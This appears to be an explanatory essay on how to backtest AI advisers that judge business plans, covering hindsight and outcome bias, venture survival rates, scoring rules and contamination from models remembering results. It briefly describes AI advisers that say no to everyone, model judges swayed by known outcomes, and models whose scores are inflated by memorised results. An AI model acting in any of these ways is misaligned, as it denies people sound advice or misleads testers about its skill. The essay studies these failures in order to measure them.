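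Even if a real lottery decided who went ahead, luck would still affect each person's result. If going ahead raised the share of people who were financially secure three years later from 15% to 20%, detecting the improvement would again take about 900 people in each group. A tester with only 50 detailed plans could instead ask experts to rate the plans, though experts may find it difficult to allow for luck when they know how a plan ended.

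## Raters who know how the plan ended

Expert raters are appealing because they can judge that a failed plan was sound but unlucky, a distinction missing from an outcome label. If a café failed because the council dug up the street a month after it opened, a rater can still approve the plan and credit an adviser who endorsed it. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a paper on testing decision-makers such as language models, argues that scoring decisions by their results is defensible only under strong assumptions, including that the decision-maker had enough information to learn the true probabilities.

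Rating plans for soundness keeps luck out of the judgment only if the raters don't know the results. Suppose a tester has 100 plans, all sound given what anyone could have known at the time, and 20 succeeded. An adviser endorses all 100, and competent raters who haven't seen the results would agree. Raters who have seen them might call the 20 successes sound but 40 of the 80 failures unsound. The adviser would then appear to have wrongly endorsed 40 plans that were merely unlucky. Because most plans fail, raters who know the results will usually make an adviser look too generous.

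### Two ways a known result changes a rating

The café needed more than a 56% chance of success to be a better choice than the cook's old job. A rater who doesn't know that the café later closed puts the chance at 65% and approves the plan.

A second rater, who knows the result, rejects the plan because its chance of success was supposedly never above 40%. This rater shows hindsight bias, since knowing the result has changed their view of how likely it was. A third rater agrees that the chance was 65% but still calls signing the lease a bad decision because the cook lost the savings. Judging the decision by its result in this way is outcome bias. The same rater can have both biases, and a tester who supplies the correct odds protects only against hindsight bias.

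### A war in Nepal with four endings

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003) reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read about 150 words describing a real event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, or a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967. One group judged how likely each of four possible outcomes had been. Four other groups read the same text plus a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as true, a different one for each group, so three of the four groups received a false ending.

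Students who did not know the ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory, on average, and the Gurkhas 21%. Students told that the British had won gave them 57%, and students told that the Gurkhas had won gave them 38%. Across all the events, students rated an outcome as more likely when they were told it had happened. This was true in all 24 comparisons, with an average increase of 10.8 percentage points.

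This alone doesn't prove an error, since a result can teach people something about the odds. Fischhoff therefore asked another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who didn't know it. Another group guessed the answers of students who had not seen the ending, and their guesses were off by 8.7 points.

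The ending also changed which facts students thought were important. Those who believed the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after early defeats. A rater's written reasons therefore don't prove that the rater ignored the result, because the result may have determined which reasons came to mind.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and an effect size of 0.60, meaning an average difference of 0.6 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found a pooled effect of only 0.12. The other failure may be an earlier report of the same study, since both added questions about depressive symptoms. Researchers have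 found hindsight bias in many other settings, so there is little doubt that it exists, but its size in short written cases is uncertain.

Asking founders years later what chance of success they had given their ventures is also no substitute for a dated forecast. In a related study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not. Founders whose ventures closed may remember having had more doubts than they did, which would make an adviser's optimism at the time look worse by comparison.

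### The same operation, with and without a death

Baron and Hershey (1988, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*) told participants the odds of a decision's success so that they could isolate the effect of knowing its outcome. In their best-known case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died. Participants were reminded to judge the quality of the thinking, then rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

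The paper reports five experiments. The effect sizes here come from its test statistics. Each is the average gap divided by the gap's standard deviation across participants.

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Gap between good and bad results | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of case | 0.35 to 0.59 |
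| 3 | 40 | Money gambles, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 2.9 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student choose for them | 18 of 56 became more willing after wins, 5 of 55 after losses | – |

The gambles are the clearest case because a fair roulette wheel decided them, so nobody could have known more than the participants did. When a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a sure $200, participants rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated him higher if the gamble would have lost than if it would have won. Raters may therefore be too harsh on an adviser who rejected a plan that someone else then carried out successfully.

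In the fifth experiment, each participant read about a fellow student who had twice picked a deck of cards for both of them, winning both times or losing both times. In one version, the student started with a deck whose mix of cards was unknown, drew a losing card and switched decks. Switching was sensible because the losing card suggested that the deck was bad. A student who had won with that deck had less reason to switch. Still, 12 of 29 participants became less willing to let the loser choose for them, compared with 1 of 29 for the winner.

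Most people in these experiments thought that results shouldn't affect how a decision is rated. Baron and Hershey asked eight participants in the first experiment, and seven held this view, but those seven still showed the bias. So did all four who believed they had ignored the results. In the fourth experiment, the decision ratings came only from people who said results should not affect their ratings.

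In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, after publicly registering their hypotheses and planned analyses. Each person saw only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, an effect size of 1.10. When the patient had made the decision, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90, an effect size of 0.77. These effect sizes are not directly comparable with those in the table, because most of the people in those earlier comparisons had seen both endings.

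Unlike the students in 1988, most of the online participants thought they should take the result into account. Only 44 said they probably or definitely should not, and even they rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. So a tester who hires raters online can't assume they share the tester's idea of a fair rating.

The effect appears in larger samples too. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) asked more than 2,000 people a version of the bypass question in two waves. In the first wave, the average rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. In the later wave, it was 1.64 after a success and 1.04 after a death. The operation appears to have had a 2% risk in the version with the death and an 8% risk in the version with the success, so participants rated the riskier decision higher because it had ended well.

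Professional experience doesn't remove either bias. Negligence depends on what a defendant could have known before the harm, but as Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) point out, courts always judge it afterwards. In an experiment summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, professional judges who knew the outcome considered the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. Dolan (2024) reports in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* that experienced pilots rated decisions in simulated flights partly by how the flights ended. An investor with 20 years of experience is probably prone to both biases too.

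### When the result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey agree that a result can tell us something about a decision when the decision-maker had information that the rater lacks. A bad result is then a reason to suspect that some of that information was unfavourable. Suppose a café closed because of damp, and the file contains nothing about the state of the building. The cook had visited the unit and may have noticed the smell, so the closure makes it a little more likely that the cook ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey observe that governments hold inquiries into disasters but seldom into policies that worked, which is reasonable when nobody outside knows what the officials knew.

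A rater can also use results to estimate the odds in similar cases. If 15 of 20 cafés on one street closed within a year, that helps the rater judge the plan for a 21st. But the rater should use those closures only to judge plans made after them.

Neither point justifies showing raters the results when backtesting advisers. The adviser never visited the unit and saw only the file, so the question is whether the file justified an endorsement. A rater who reads the same file has all the information the adviser had about the plan, so the result can't reveal anything else the adviser knew. A tester who wants to judge the cook's decision might reasonably consider the result, but should give it little weight because one failure is weak evidence about a plan.

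### Language models as raters

A tester may want a language model to rate the plans, because people take a long time to read thousands of them. But results affected the judgment of at least one well-known model, OpenAI's GPT-4, even more plainly than they affect people's. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested models on medical cases designed to reveal ten biases. GPT-4 rated a treatment as inappropriate in 85% of cases when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. PsyPost calls this hindsight bias, though it may equally be outcome bias, since the verdict on the treatment changed with the result.

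Wang and Redelmeier (2025), in *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, gave one of OpenAI's GPT models ten cases, with and without a request to keep cognitive biases in mind. With the request, its answers were 50% longer and mentioned cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%. A tester who read those answers might easily conclude that the bias was gone.

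*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which tests seven language models as judges, lists a related bias called "fallacy oversight". A judge with this bias overlooks errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final answer is correct. This would do more damage in rating business plans than in marking arithmetic, because a correct sum is at least some evidence of correct reasoning, while a café can survive for reasons unrelated to its plan.

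GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its 85-point gap is a poor guide to how current models behave. Testers can easily measure the gap in any model they plan to use.

### A rating procedure

The first step is to hide the result, because asking raters to ignore it doesn't work well. Fischhoff's students did almost as badly when they tried to ignore the result as when they didn't. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective on the field, concludes that warning people about the bias has "no discernible effect". For models, *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) also favours withholding the biasing information.

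Raters should not see any results until they have finished the whole batch. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study in which people's memories of their own estimates shifted after they learned the true values of other items in the same domain. A rater who learns that three cafés failed may therefore misremember what they thought of the fourth. Where possible, raters should also read the owner's original text rather than a later summary. In one experiment in the dissertation *I knew it all along*, reading an article distorted by hindsight could increase the reader's own hindsight bias.

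Hiding the result is useless if the rater recognises the company, so the tester should also remove recognisable cases. Fischhoff chose events obscure enough that students wouldn't know the real ending. A tester can ask human raters after each plan whether they think they know the business, and discard the rating if they say yes. The tester needs other checks for models, because a model may recognise a plan without mentioning it. Removing famous cases also removes many of the largest successes, so the tester should report how many plans were dropped.

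Raters should then give a probability of success before any verdict. The evidence for this order is thin, and Baron and Hershey's experiments show that knowing the result affects people's verdicts even when they also know the probability. But writing the probability down keeps raters from misremembering it later, as people did with their Nixon forecasts, and lets the tester check it against what happened. Asking first what the owner was trying to achieve may also help. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which drawing attention to decision-makers' intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias.

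Some raters will know a result whatever the tester does. A common remedy is to tell them to "consider the opposite", meaning to imagine how the plan could have ended differently. In his review, Fischhoff says only that helping people reconstruct their past perspective might work. In the 1975 experiments, students had to give a probability to all four endings and still favoured the one they had been told had happened. Most of Baron and Hershey's participants rated the same decision with both endings. Many remembered their first rating and repeated it, but on average the bias remained. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) found that asking models for several estimates doesn't reliably remove bias either. The instruction is worth including if a rater already knows the result, but it can't replace hiding the result.

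The last step is to measure how strongly results would affect these raters if they did know them. After the main batch, the tester gives them extra plans with a stated result, chosen at random, so that some raters read that a café thrived and others that the same café closed. Then

remaining bias = average rating with "succeeded" − average rating with "failed"

If the raters ignored the results, this difference would be zero apart from chance. Fischhoff's false endings used the same idea. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) similarly attached irrelevant labels to answers, such as a supposed author or date, and measured how language models' verdicts changed. A model can rate each version in a separate conversation with no memory of the other, which people can't do. Everything else in the file has to stay the same, including the order of its details, since reordering a patient's details changed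 GPT-4's diagnoses. Human raters should be told afterwards that some of the results were false.

A third version with no result is worth adding. Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues had one for the bypass case, so we can't tell from their figures whether a success raises ratings, a death lowers them, or both. If knowing the result only lowered the ratings of failures, a test for over-endorsement would make advisers look too generous.

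A tester would need about 13 independent ratings of each version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Aiyer and colleagues found for physicians. A gap of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 390. If the bias turns out to be large, finding new raters who don't know the results would be safer than subtracting the average gap from ratings made with the results known, because the average doesn't show which plans the raters misjudged.

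Raters who don't know the results can still be too generous, and an adviser who agreed with them would be too generous as well. The tester should therefore check whether the raters' probabilities are well calibrated, just as they would check an adviser's.

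## Low success rates and the adviser who always says no

Whether a 60% estimate is too generous depends on how often plans of that kind succeed. For new ventures, the success rate ranges from about half to less than 4%, largely because people define success differently.

### How often ventures succeed

| What counts as success | Which ventures | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Still active after five years | British businesses born in 2019 | 38.4% |
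| Still open after five years | US business locations opened in the year to March 2019 | 51.6% |
| Still open after five years | Florida business locations opened in the year to March 2021 | 45.2% |
| Still open after ten years | US business locations opened in 2013 | 34.7% |
| Investors at least got their money back | Venture capital financings over about a decade | Just over a third |
| Investors got back ten times their money or more | The same financings | Under 4% |

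The British figure comes from the Office for National Statistics' bulletin *Business demography, UK: 2024*. The American figures all come originally from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Pennsylvania ranks among top states for new business survival* (Axios, 2025) gives the national five-year rate, *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (WFTV, 2026) gives Florida's, and *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024) gives the ten-year rate.

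The gap between Britain and the United States partly reflects what each country counts. The British bulletin counts whole businesses from the date they register for sales tax or payroll. The American data count locations, so a new branch of a coffee chain counts as a birth. According to the Utah Department of Workforce Services' *Establishment Turnover in Utah* (2025), the American data also leave out any business that closed before its first March, so a café that opened in May and closed at Christmas never appears. Britain's figures include many tiny companies. Of about 317,000 businesses born in 2024, only 97,000 had two or more employees. The figures also include batches of companies registered at a single address, which helped push five-year survival in the West Midlands down to 30.6%, against 43.5% in the South West.

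Newspapers more often report how many businesses closed in a year, which is a poor guide to a new venture's chances because young businesses close faster than old ones. Ingham (2026), in *Active business count returns above 2019 level after two years of decline*, puts the British closure rate for 2025 at 9.4%. If new businesses closed at that rate, 61% of them would last five years, compared with the actual 38%. In Florida, 23% of the new locations had gone within a year, but only about 10% of those that reached their fourth anniversary closed before their fifth.

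The rate also varies by year and industry. Florida's five-year rate was 49.4% for locations that opened one year earlier. In Britain, 12.9% of hotels, restaurants and other food businesses closed in 2024, compared with 9.8% of all businesses, so the national survival rate probably overstates the chances of the cook's café.

Investors have stricter standards. Many venture capitalists say that a third of their companies fail, a third return the money and a third do well. *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2014) checked this rule against data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures and concluded that it was wrong. An update, *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* (Levine, 2019), reports that almost two-thirds of financings in the previous decade lost money. These figures count rounds of funding, not companies, so one company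 can be a success for its early backers and a failure for its late ones. Every company in the data had already found an investor, so among all founders who ask for venture capital, the share who return ten times the money must be far below 4%.

### Right nine times in ten without reading a plan

An adviser who rejects every plan unread shows no skill, but its accuracy depends on how often plans succeed. It would be correct on 48% of the new American locations if success means lasting five years, and on more than 96% of the venture financings if success means a tenfold return.

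An adviser who rejected all the Canadian inventions graded between 1989 and 1993 would have been right 89.3% of the time. The analysts, who spent five to seven hours on each idea, were right 78.9% of the time. Åstebro and Koehler call blanket refusal "non-diagnostic" because it gives every inventor the same answer, and they point out that it would defeat the purpose of the service. They also consider an adviser who endorses 60 ideas at random, the same number as actually sold. This adviser would find only about seven of the successes but would still be right about 81% of the time, more often than the analysts.

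Accuracy can even rise while an adviser gets worse at the job. The analysts' accuracy went up to 81.1% after 1993, although their recall fell from 75% to 35%. Had they kept their earlier recall and false positive rate, they would have endorsed 30 of the 40 successes instead of 14 and been right about 79% of the time. Their stricter grading missed 16 more successes but avoided about 26 wrong endorsements, a net gain of ten correct verdicts. (Rejecting everything would have scored 91.4%.)

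A developer who tuned an AI adviser for accuracy on plans like these would push it towards saying no to everyone, and could then present the result as a fix for over-endorsement.

### Scores that refusal cannot win

A tester can avoid this by choosing a measure on which rejecting everything scores zero. The simplest is recall minus the false positive rate, sometimes called Youden's index. For an adviser who rejects everything, both rates are zero, so the score is zero. For one who endorses everything, both are one, so the score is again zero. Tossing a coin also scores zero on average. The Canadian analysts scored 0.54 on the earlier ideas and 0.20 on the later ones, a decline that wasn't visible in their accuracy.

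Another option is precision divided by the base rate, often called lift. It measures how many times more likely an endorsed plan is to succeed than a plan picked at random. An adviser who endorses every plan has a lift of exactly 1. Lift is undefined for an adviser who rejects every plan, because there are no endorsed plans to count.

| Adviser | Accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything | Recall minus false positive rate | Precision ÷ base rate |
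|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian analysts, 1989–93 | 79% | 89% | 0.54 | 2.8 |
| Canadian analysts, 1994–2001 | 81% | 91% | 0.20 | 2.1 |
| Qu's plain language model | 77% | 76% | 0.07 | 3.6 |
| Qu's longer procedure | 82% | 76% | 0.52 | 2.6 |

Qu's plain model has the highest lift in the table, but it endorsed only eight of 396 startups and missed 93% of the successes. An adviser can easily raise its lift by endorsing only the most obvious winners, so testers should report lift together with recall. Lift also has a maximum of 1 divided by the base rate, which was about 4 for Qu's startups and about 9 for the earlier inventions, so testers should not compare lifts from collections with very different base rates.

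If the adviser states probabilities, the tester can use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. Someone who knew only the base rate, m, and stated it for every plan would score m(1 − m), so a natural yardstick is

relative score = 1 − (adviser's Brier score ÷ m(1 − m))

This is the R² from the Fragile Families Challenge applied to yes/no results. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and someone who always states the base rate gets 0. An adviser who gave each of the earlier inventions a 0% chance would get −0.12. The score is negative because the adviser would be claiming certainty that every invention would fail, when 11% of them did sell.

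The relative score can also test the remedy that Åstebro and Koehler proposed, which was to tell inventors how often past ideas with their grade had sold. This method scores 0.26 on the 1989–93 ideas, from which those percentages come. On the 1994–2001 ideas, the same percentages score about −0.01, slightly worse than telling every inventor 11%. The two A-graded ideas that failed lower the score, but without them it is still barely above zero. Bad luck may explain part of this result, since the later sample had only 40 successes. Even so, a table of past results can go out of date quickly when the graders' habits change.

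### When a yes is worth the risk

A good score on these measures still doesn't tell the cook whether to sign the lease. That depends on what is at stake. The threshold for the cook's café is easier to apply to other plans in terms of a gain and a loss, meaning how much better or worse off than under the next-best option the owner would be if the plan succeeds or fails. Endorsing it pays on average when

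p × gain > (1 − p) × loss, or p > loss ÷ (gain + loss)

where p is the chance of success. The cook's gain is $132,000 and the loss $168,000, which gives the same 56% as before.

The chance of success that makes a plan worth trying depends only on the ratio of the gain from success to the loss from failure. If the two are equal, the plan needs a 50% chance. If the gain is four times the loss, it needs 20%, and if the gain is 19 times the loss, it needs 5%. A British business with the average 38% chance of lasting five years would be worth starting only if the gain from surviving were more than 1.6 times the loss from closing.

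Whether the Canadian analysts were more useful than blanket refusal depends on the same ratio. From 1989 to 1993, they endorsed 45 ideas that sold and 103 that didn't. Rejecting everything would have missed the 45 successes and avoided the 103 failures. The analysts were therefore more useful only if the gain from a success was more than about 2.3 times the loss from a failure (103 ÷ 45). In the later period, they endorsed 14 successes and 62 failures, so the ratio has to be above 4.4.

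The analysts' advice also stops being useful when the gain is large enough that it makes sense to try every idea. This happens at about 26 times the loss for the earlier ideas and about 14 times for the later ones. The next table shows what each policy would have been worth on the 559 earlier ideas if every inventor had followed the advice and each failure had lost one unit.

| Gain from a success ÷ loss from a failure | Reject everything | Follow the analysts | Endorse everything |
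|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −58 | −439 |
| 3 | 0 | 32 | −319 |
| 10 | 0 | 347 | 101 |
| 30 | 0 | 1,247 | 1,301 |

These totals count grades A, B and C together, which hides how different they were. An idea was worth pursuing if the gain was more than 0.4 times the loss for an A, 3.2 times for a B, 4.1 times for a C and 23 times for a D. An inventor who stood to gain three times the possible loss should therefore have gone ahead only with an A. An adviser that gives grades or probabilities, rather than a plain yes or no, lets people set a threshold that fits their own stakes instead of having to accept the adviser's.

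Every summary score has such a ratio built in. Accuracy counts a missed success and a wrong endorsement as equally bad, so its ratio is 1, and at that ratio blanket refusal was the best of the three policies. Recall minus the false positive rate gives successes and failures equal total weight, however rare successes are. On the earlier inventions, where failures outnumbered successes by 499 to 60, its ratio is 8.3. A tester who reports only one of these scores has in effect decided how much a missed success matters, and should say so.

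Nobody knows the right ratio for the inventors. Most of the inventions that Åstebro followed to market lost money, so the typical "missed success" would have been another loss. The average gain depends heavily on the six inventions with enormous returns. Åstebro and Koehler cite two earlier analyses that found the advice was worth more to inventors than it cost. That seems plausible, though the finding depends on a handful of very profitable inventions.

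### A hundred bets or one

Venture capital is the extreme case of rare, large gains. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies. Sixty-four return nothing, 32 return $1.5 million each, three return $10 million each and one returns $60 million. The numbers are invented, but the shares of losers and big winners are close to Levine's. The fund gets back $138 million, for a profit of $38 million. Without its biggest winner, it would lose $21 million of the $99 million invested.

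If success means a tenfold return, an adviser who always says no is right about 96 of the 100 companies, but following that advice would cost the fund its whole profit. Better measures, such as precision and recall, can also mislead. Suppose two advisers each endorse 40 of the companies, including 24 that return nothing, 13 that return $1.5 million and three of the four big winners. Both have a recall of 75% and a precision of 7.5%. But the adviser who missed one of the $10 million companies would have made the fund $59.5 million, and the adviser who missed the $60 million company would have made it $9.5 million.

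Scoring such advisers by money earned instead would make the ranking depend on a single company, whose success may have been mostly luck. The tester would need thousands of plans to get a stable ranking.

Real venture capital funds depend on a few companies for their returns. Andreessen Horowitz's *performance data and the babe ruth effect in venture capital* describes records from hundreds of funds going back to 1985, in which returns were highly concentrated in about 6% of investments. (Babe Ruth was a baseball player who struck out often but hit many home runs.) The CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment analysts, works through a portfolio of 100 equal investments and traces the results to the price paid, the share of companies that avoid total loss, and the frequency of returns of 20, 50 or 100 times the money. An adviser who always says no would avoid every loss but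 miss all of these large returns.

The founder of one of these companies is in a different position from the fund. Suppose a startup has a 4% chance of returning 40 times the money put into it, and otherwise returns nothing. On average each dollar brings back $1.60. The chance of coming out ahead depends on how many such bets a person can make:

| Number of equal bets | Chance of making a profit |
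|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The table assumes that each startup succeeds or fails independently. In practice, a bad year for one industry can cause many companies to fail together, so a large fund's real chances are somewhat lower than the table shows. But an investor can still spread the risk across many companies, while most founders can run only one at a time.

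The threshold formula can account for this if gains and losses are measured by how much they matter to the person. Economists often assume that each doubling of someone's wealth is worth about the same, so that going from $50,000 to $100,000 matters as much as going from $1 million to $2 million. A founder who has $100,000 and puts $90,000 into the startup would end up with $3.61 million if it succeeds, a gain of 5.2 doublings, or $10,000 if it fails, a loss of 3.3 doublings. The founder should want a chance of success of at least 3.3 ÷ (5.2 + 3.3), or 39%, while anything above 2.5% is enough for an investor with money to spare.

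So a startup with a 4% chance is a good bet for the investor and a terrible one for the founder. The 39% figure depends on the assumption about doublings, and a founder whose investors put up the money and pay a salary is risking much less. Still, an AI adviser trained on a lot of investors' writing about bold bets could easily give the founder the answer that suits an investor. A backtest that scored the adviser by fund returns would count that answer as correct.

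### Is no a fair default?

There is a reasonable case for an adviser who says no by default to people staking their savings. The cook needs a 56% chance, and the five-year survival rates in Britain, Florida and the United States as a whole are all lower, so an adviser who knows nothing else about the café should reject it. A wrong no is also easier to undo than a wrong yes. After a wrong no, the cook still has the job and the $60,000 and can usually look for another unit next year, but a wrong yes may tie the cook to a lease.

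Such an adviser may still be needed even though people dislike losses. Andreessen Horowitz notes that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and treats this as a handicap for investors, who have to put up with many failures. The same caution looks more like good sense in someone who has a single chance and a family to support. But the people who ask for advice about a venture aren't typical of the public. The Canadian inventors were more overconfident than most people, and 29% of them kept spending money after the centre told them to stop.

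Scott Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticises always-sceptical advisers by describing experts who each follow a rule that is nearly always right. A security guard assumes that every noise is the wind. A forecaster dismisses every prediction of dramatic change, so he never falls for hype. A professional sceptic investigates strange claims, finds them all false, and eventually dismisses new ones without looking. Each has an excellent record, but Alexander writes that the forecaster "could be profitably replaced with a rock" with the rule carved into it.

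The objection is that the sceptical expert's verdict isn't worth paying for, because anyone who knows the base rate can already predict it. The sceptic's good record is also a danger, because people may mistake a long run of correct rejections for good judgment and trust the next one more than they should. Similarly, a guard hired to catch burglars is no use if he dismisses every noise, including the one a burglar makes.

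In *Rock is Strong*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that such rules have an obvious appeal. If someone only wants an answer that is almost always right, there are places where a rock will do. The guard in Alexander's essay, for example, works in a pillow shop and might go a whole career without meeting a burglar. By the threshold formula, always saying no is fine as long as no plan in the set has a chance of success above its threshold. That may be true of people who want to put their savings into a restaurant, but it is clearly false of the inventors with A grades in the earlier Canadian sample, 71% of whom sold their inventions.

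Investors sometimes publish the successes they turned down. Bessemer Venture Partners, an American firm, keeps what it calls its anti-portfolio, which includes Google and Airbnb. Such lists are a useful reminder that a missed success can cost more than dozens of failed investments. But they record only the rejections that proved wrong, and leave out the thousands of companies that the same firm turned down and that came to nothing. This is the opposite fault to that of case collections that leave out failures, and it makes the lists nearly worthless as evidence that investors are too sceptical.

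The case for saying no by default is weaker for personal plans. In Levitt's coin-toss study, people who were torn over an important change seem to have been happier six months later if the coin led them to make it. An adviser who always said no would have given them bad advice on average.

So it is reasonable to demand strong evidence before telling someone to risk their savings, but the adviser should decide by comparing the plan's chance of success with that person's threshold. A tester can check this by showing an adviser the same café plan with two different owners. The cook would give up $168,000 in wages over the four years. The other owner has the same savings and a secure pension, and would give up only $30,000 from part-time work, which lowers the threshold to 10%. An adviser that puts the café's chance at 35% should tell the cook to keep the job and the pensioner to go ahead. An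 adviser that is always sceptical will tell both not to open the café, and one that is too eager to please will tell both to go ahead.

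## When the model already knows how the plan ended

All these scores are meant to measure how well the adviser predicts the result, but a language model may be remembering it instead, with no outward sign.

### How a result gets into a verdict

A company's name is the most direct cue for a model to recall how a plan ended. In July 2020 Kodak, the camera company, announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 model only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date of the jump, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. If it had also read the announcement and called it good news, nobody could have told whether that answer was based on the announcement or on recall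 of the price rise.

Removing a company's name doesn't always hide its identity, because the details of the plan can identify it. A 2008 plan to rent out air mattresses in strangers' homes is obviously Airbnb's, even under another name.

Later writing can also influence a model that doesn't recognise the plan. Sleeping in a stranger's spare room sounded reckless to many people in 2008, but a lot of articles have since explained why it was a good idea. A model trained on those articles may be too ready to endorse the same idea in the plan of a forgotten rival that failed.

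Even a date can lead a model to use its knowledge of what happened later. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly economic data going back to 2005 and asked them to predict the market's direction. Jia measured how much more pessimistic they were about crisis months, such as those of late 2008, than about calm years. Adding the date to the data significantly widened this difference in all six models of the 2026 generation and in four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 that Jia could measure. When Jia put a false date on the data, the models' pessimism followed that date. An adviser shown a café plan dated January 2020 might similarly reject it because of the pandemic, which the cook could not have foreseen.

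Advisers that search the web, as in Qu's longer procedure, can also find the result there. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* tested three models on questions that were answered only after the models were trained, so they couldn't have remembered the answers. The search tool was supposed to return only pages from before a set date, but later information still accounted for 17% to 19% of the reasoning behind the models' predictions, weighted by influence. Some pages carried the wrong date, and others had changed since publication.

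### How memory hides over-endorsement

Suppose a tester collects 200 plans, of which 40 succeeded, and the adviser recognises half of the 200. Among those, it endorses every plan that succeeded and rejects every plan that failed. It endorses nine in ten of the other plans, whatever their merits.

| | Recognised | Not recognised | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed and succeeded | 20 | 18 | 38 |
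| Endorsed and failed | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Rejected but succeeded | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Rejected and failed | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Precision | 100% | 20% | 35% |
| Recall | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 90% | 45% |

This adviser can't judge plans at all. When it doesn't recognise a plan, it is as likely to endorse a failure as a success. Yet its recall minus its false positive rate is 0.50 over the whole test, almost as good as the Canadian analysts' 0.54. It endorses 55% of the plans in the test, but it would endorse 90% of plans that nobody has written about, such as the cook's.

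Real collections may well contain many recognisable plans, because famous successes and notorious failures leave the most documents and are the easiest to label.

A faint memory can do much of the same damage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe memory as a pull on the forecast:

stated probability = (1 − w) × honest probability + w × result

The strength of memory's pull, w, is the fraction of the distance, from 0 to 1, that it moves a forecast toward the actual result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose an adviser with no memory of the result would give a café an 80% chance of success, and the café failed. The squared error would be 0.64. If w is 0.5, the adviser states 40% instead, and the error falls to 0.16. Memory has removed three-quarters of the error and has probably turned an endorsement into a rejection. In general, memory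 removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error.

Remembering the outcome helps most when the adviser's forecast would otherwise have been furthest from the truth. For an overly generous adviser, those are the forecasts for plans that failed. A more careful adviser that would have given the same café 30% gains only 0.07 from half-remembering the outcome, while the generous one gains 0.48. Contamination therefore helps over-endorsing advisers most and could put them ahead of better ones.

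Zhang and Stadie measured how much knowing the results improves a model's forecasts. They trained two copies of a model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The two sets of documents were the same except that only one stated the results. Stating the result in one document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and stating it in 64 improved the score by 0.06. With 64 documents, the gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest, although the formula overstated the gain for the hardest ones.

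### Asking the model what it remembers

The easiest check is to ask the model directly. The tester shows it the plan as the adviser will see it and asks it to name the company. In a separate conversation, the tester gives the model only the business's real name, location and opening date, and asks whether it was still trading three years later, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The tester then compares both answers with the facts.

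That comparison is necessary because models guess. Jia asked models to recall which way the market had moved in particular months, repeating each question 20 times. Three small models were right 43% to 50% of the time, no better than chance, while a larger one was right 68%. Asking a model whether it knows the result is a different test from asking for the result, so *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) examines models' recall and their claims about their own knowledge together.

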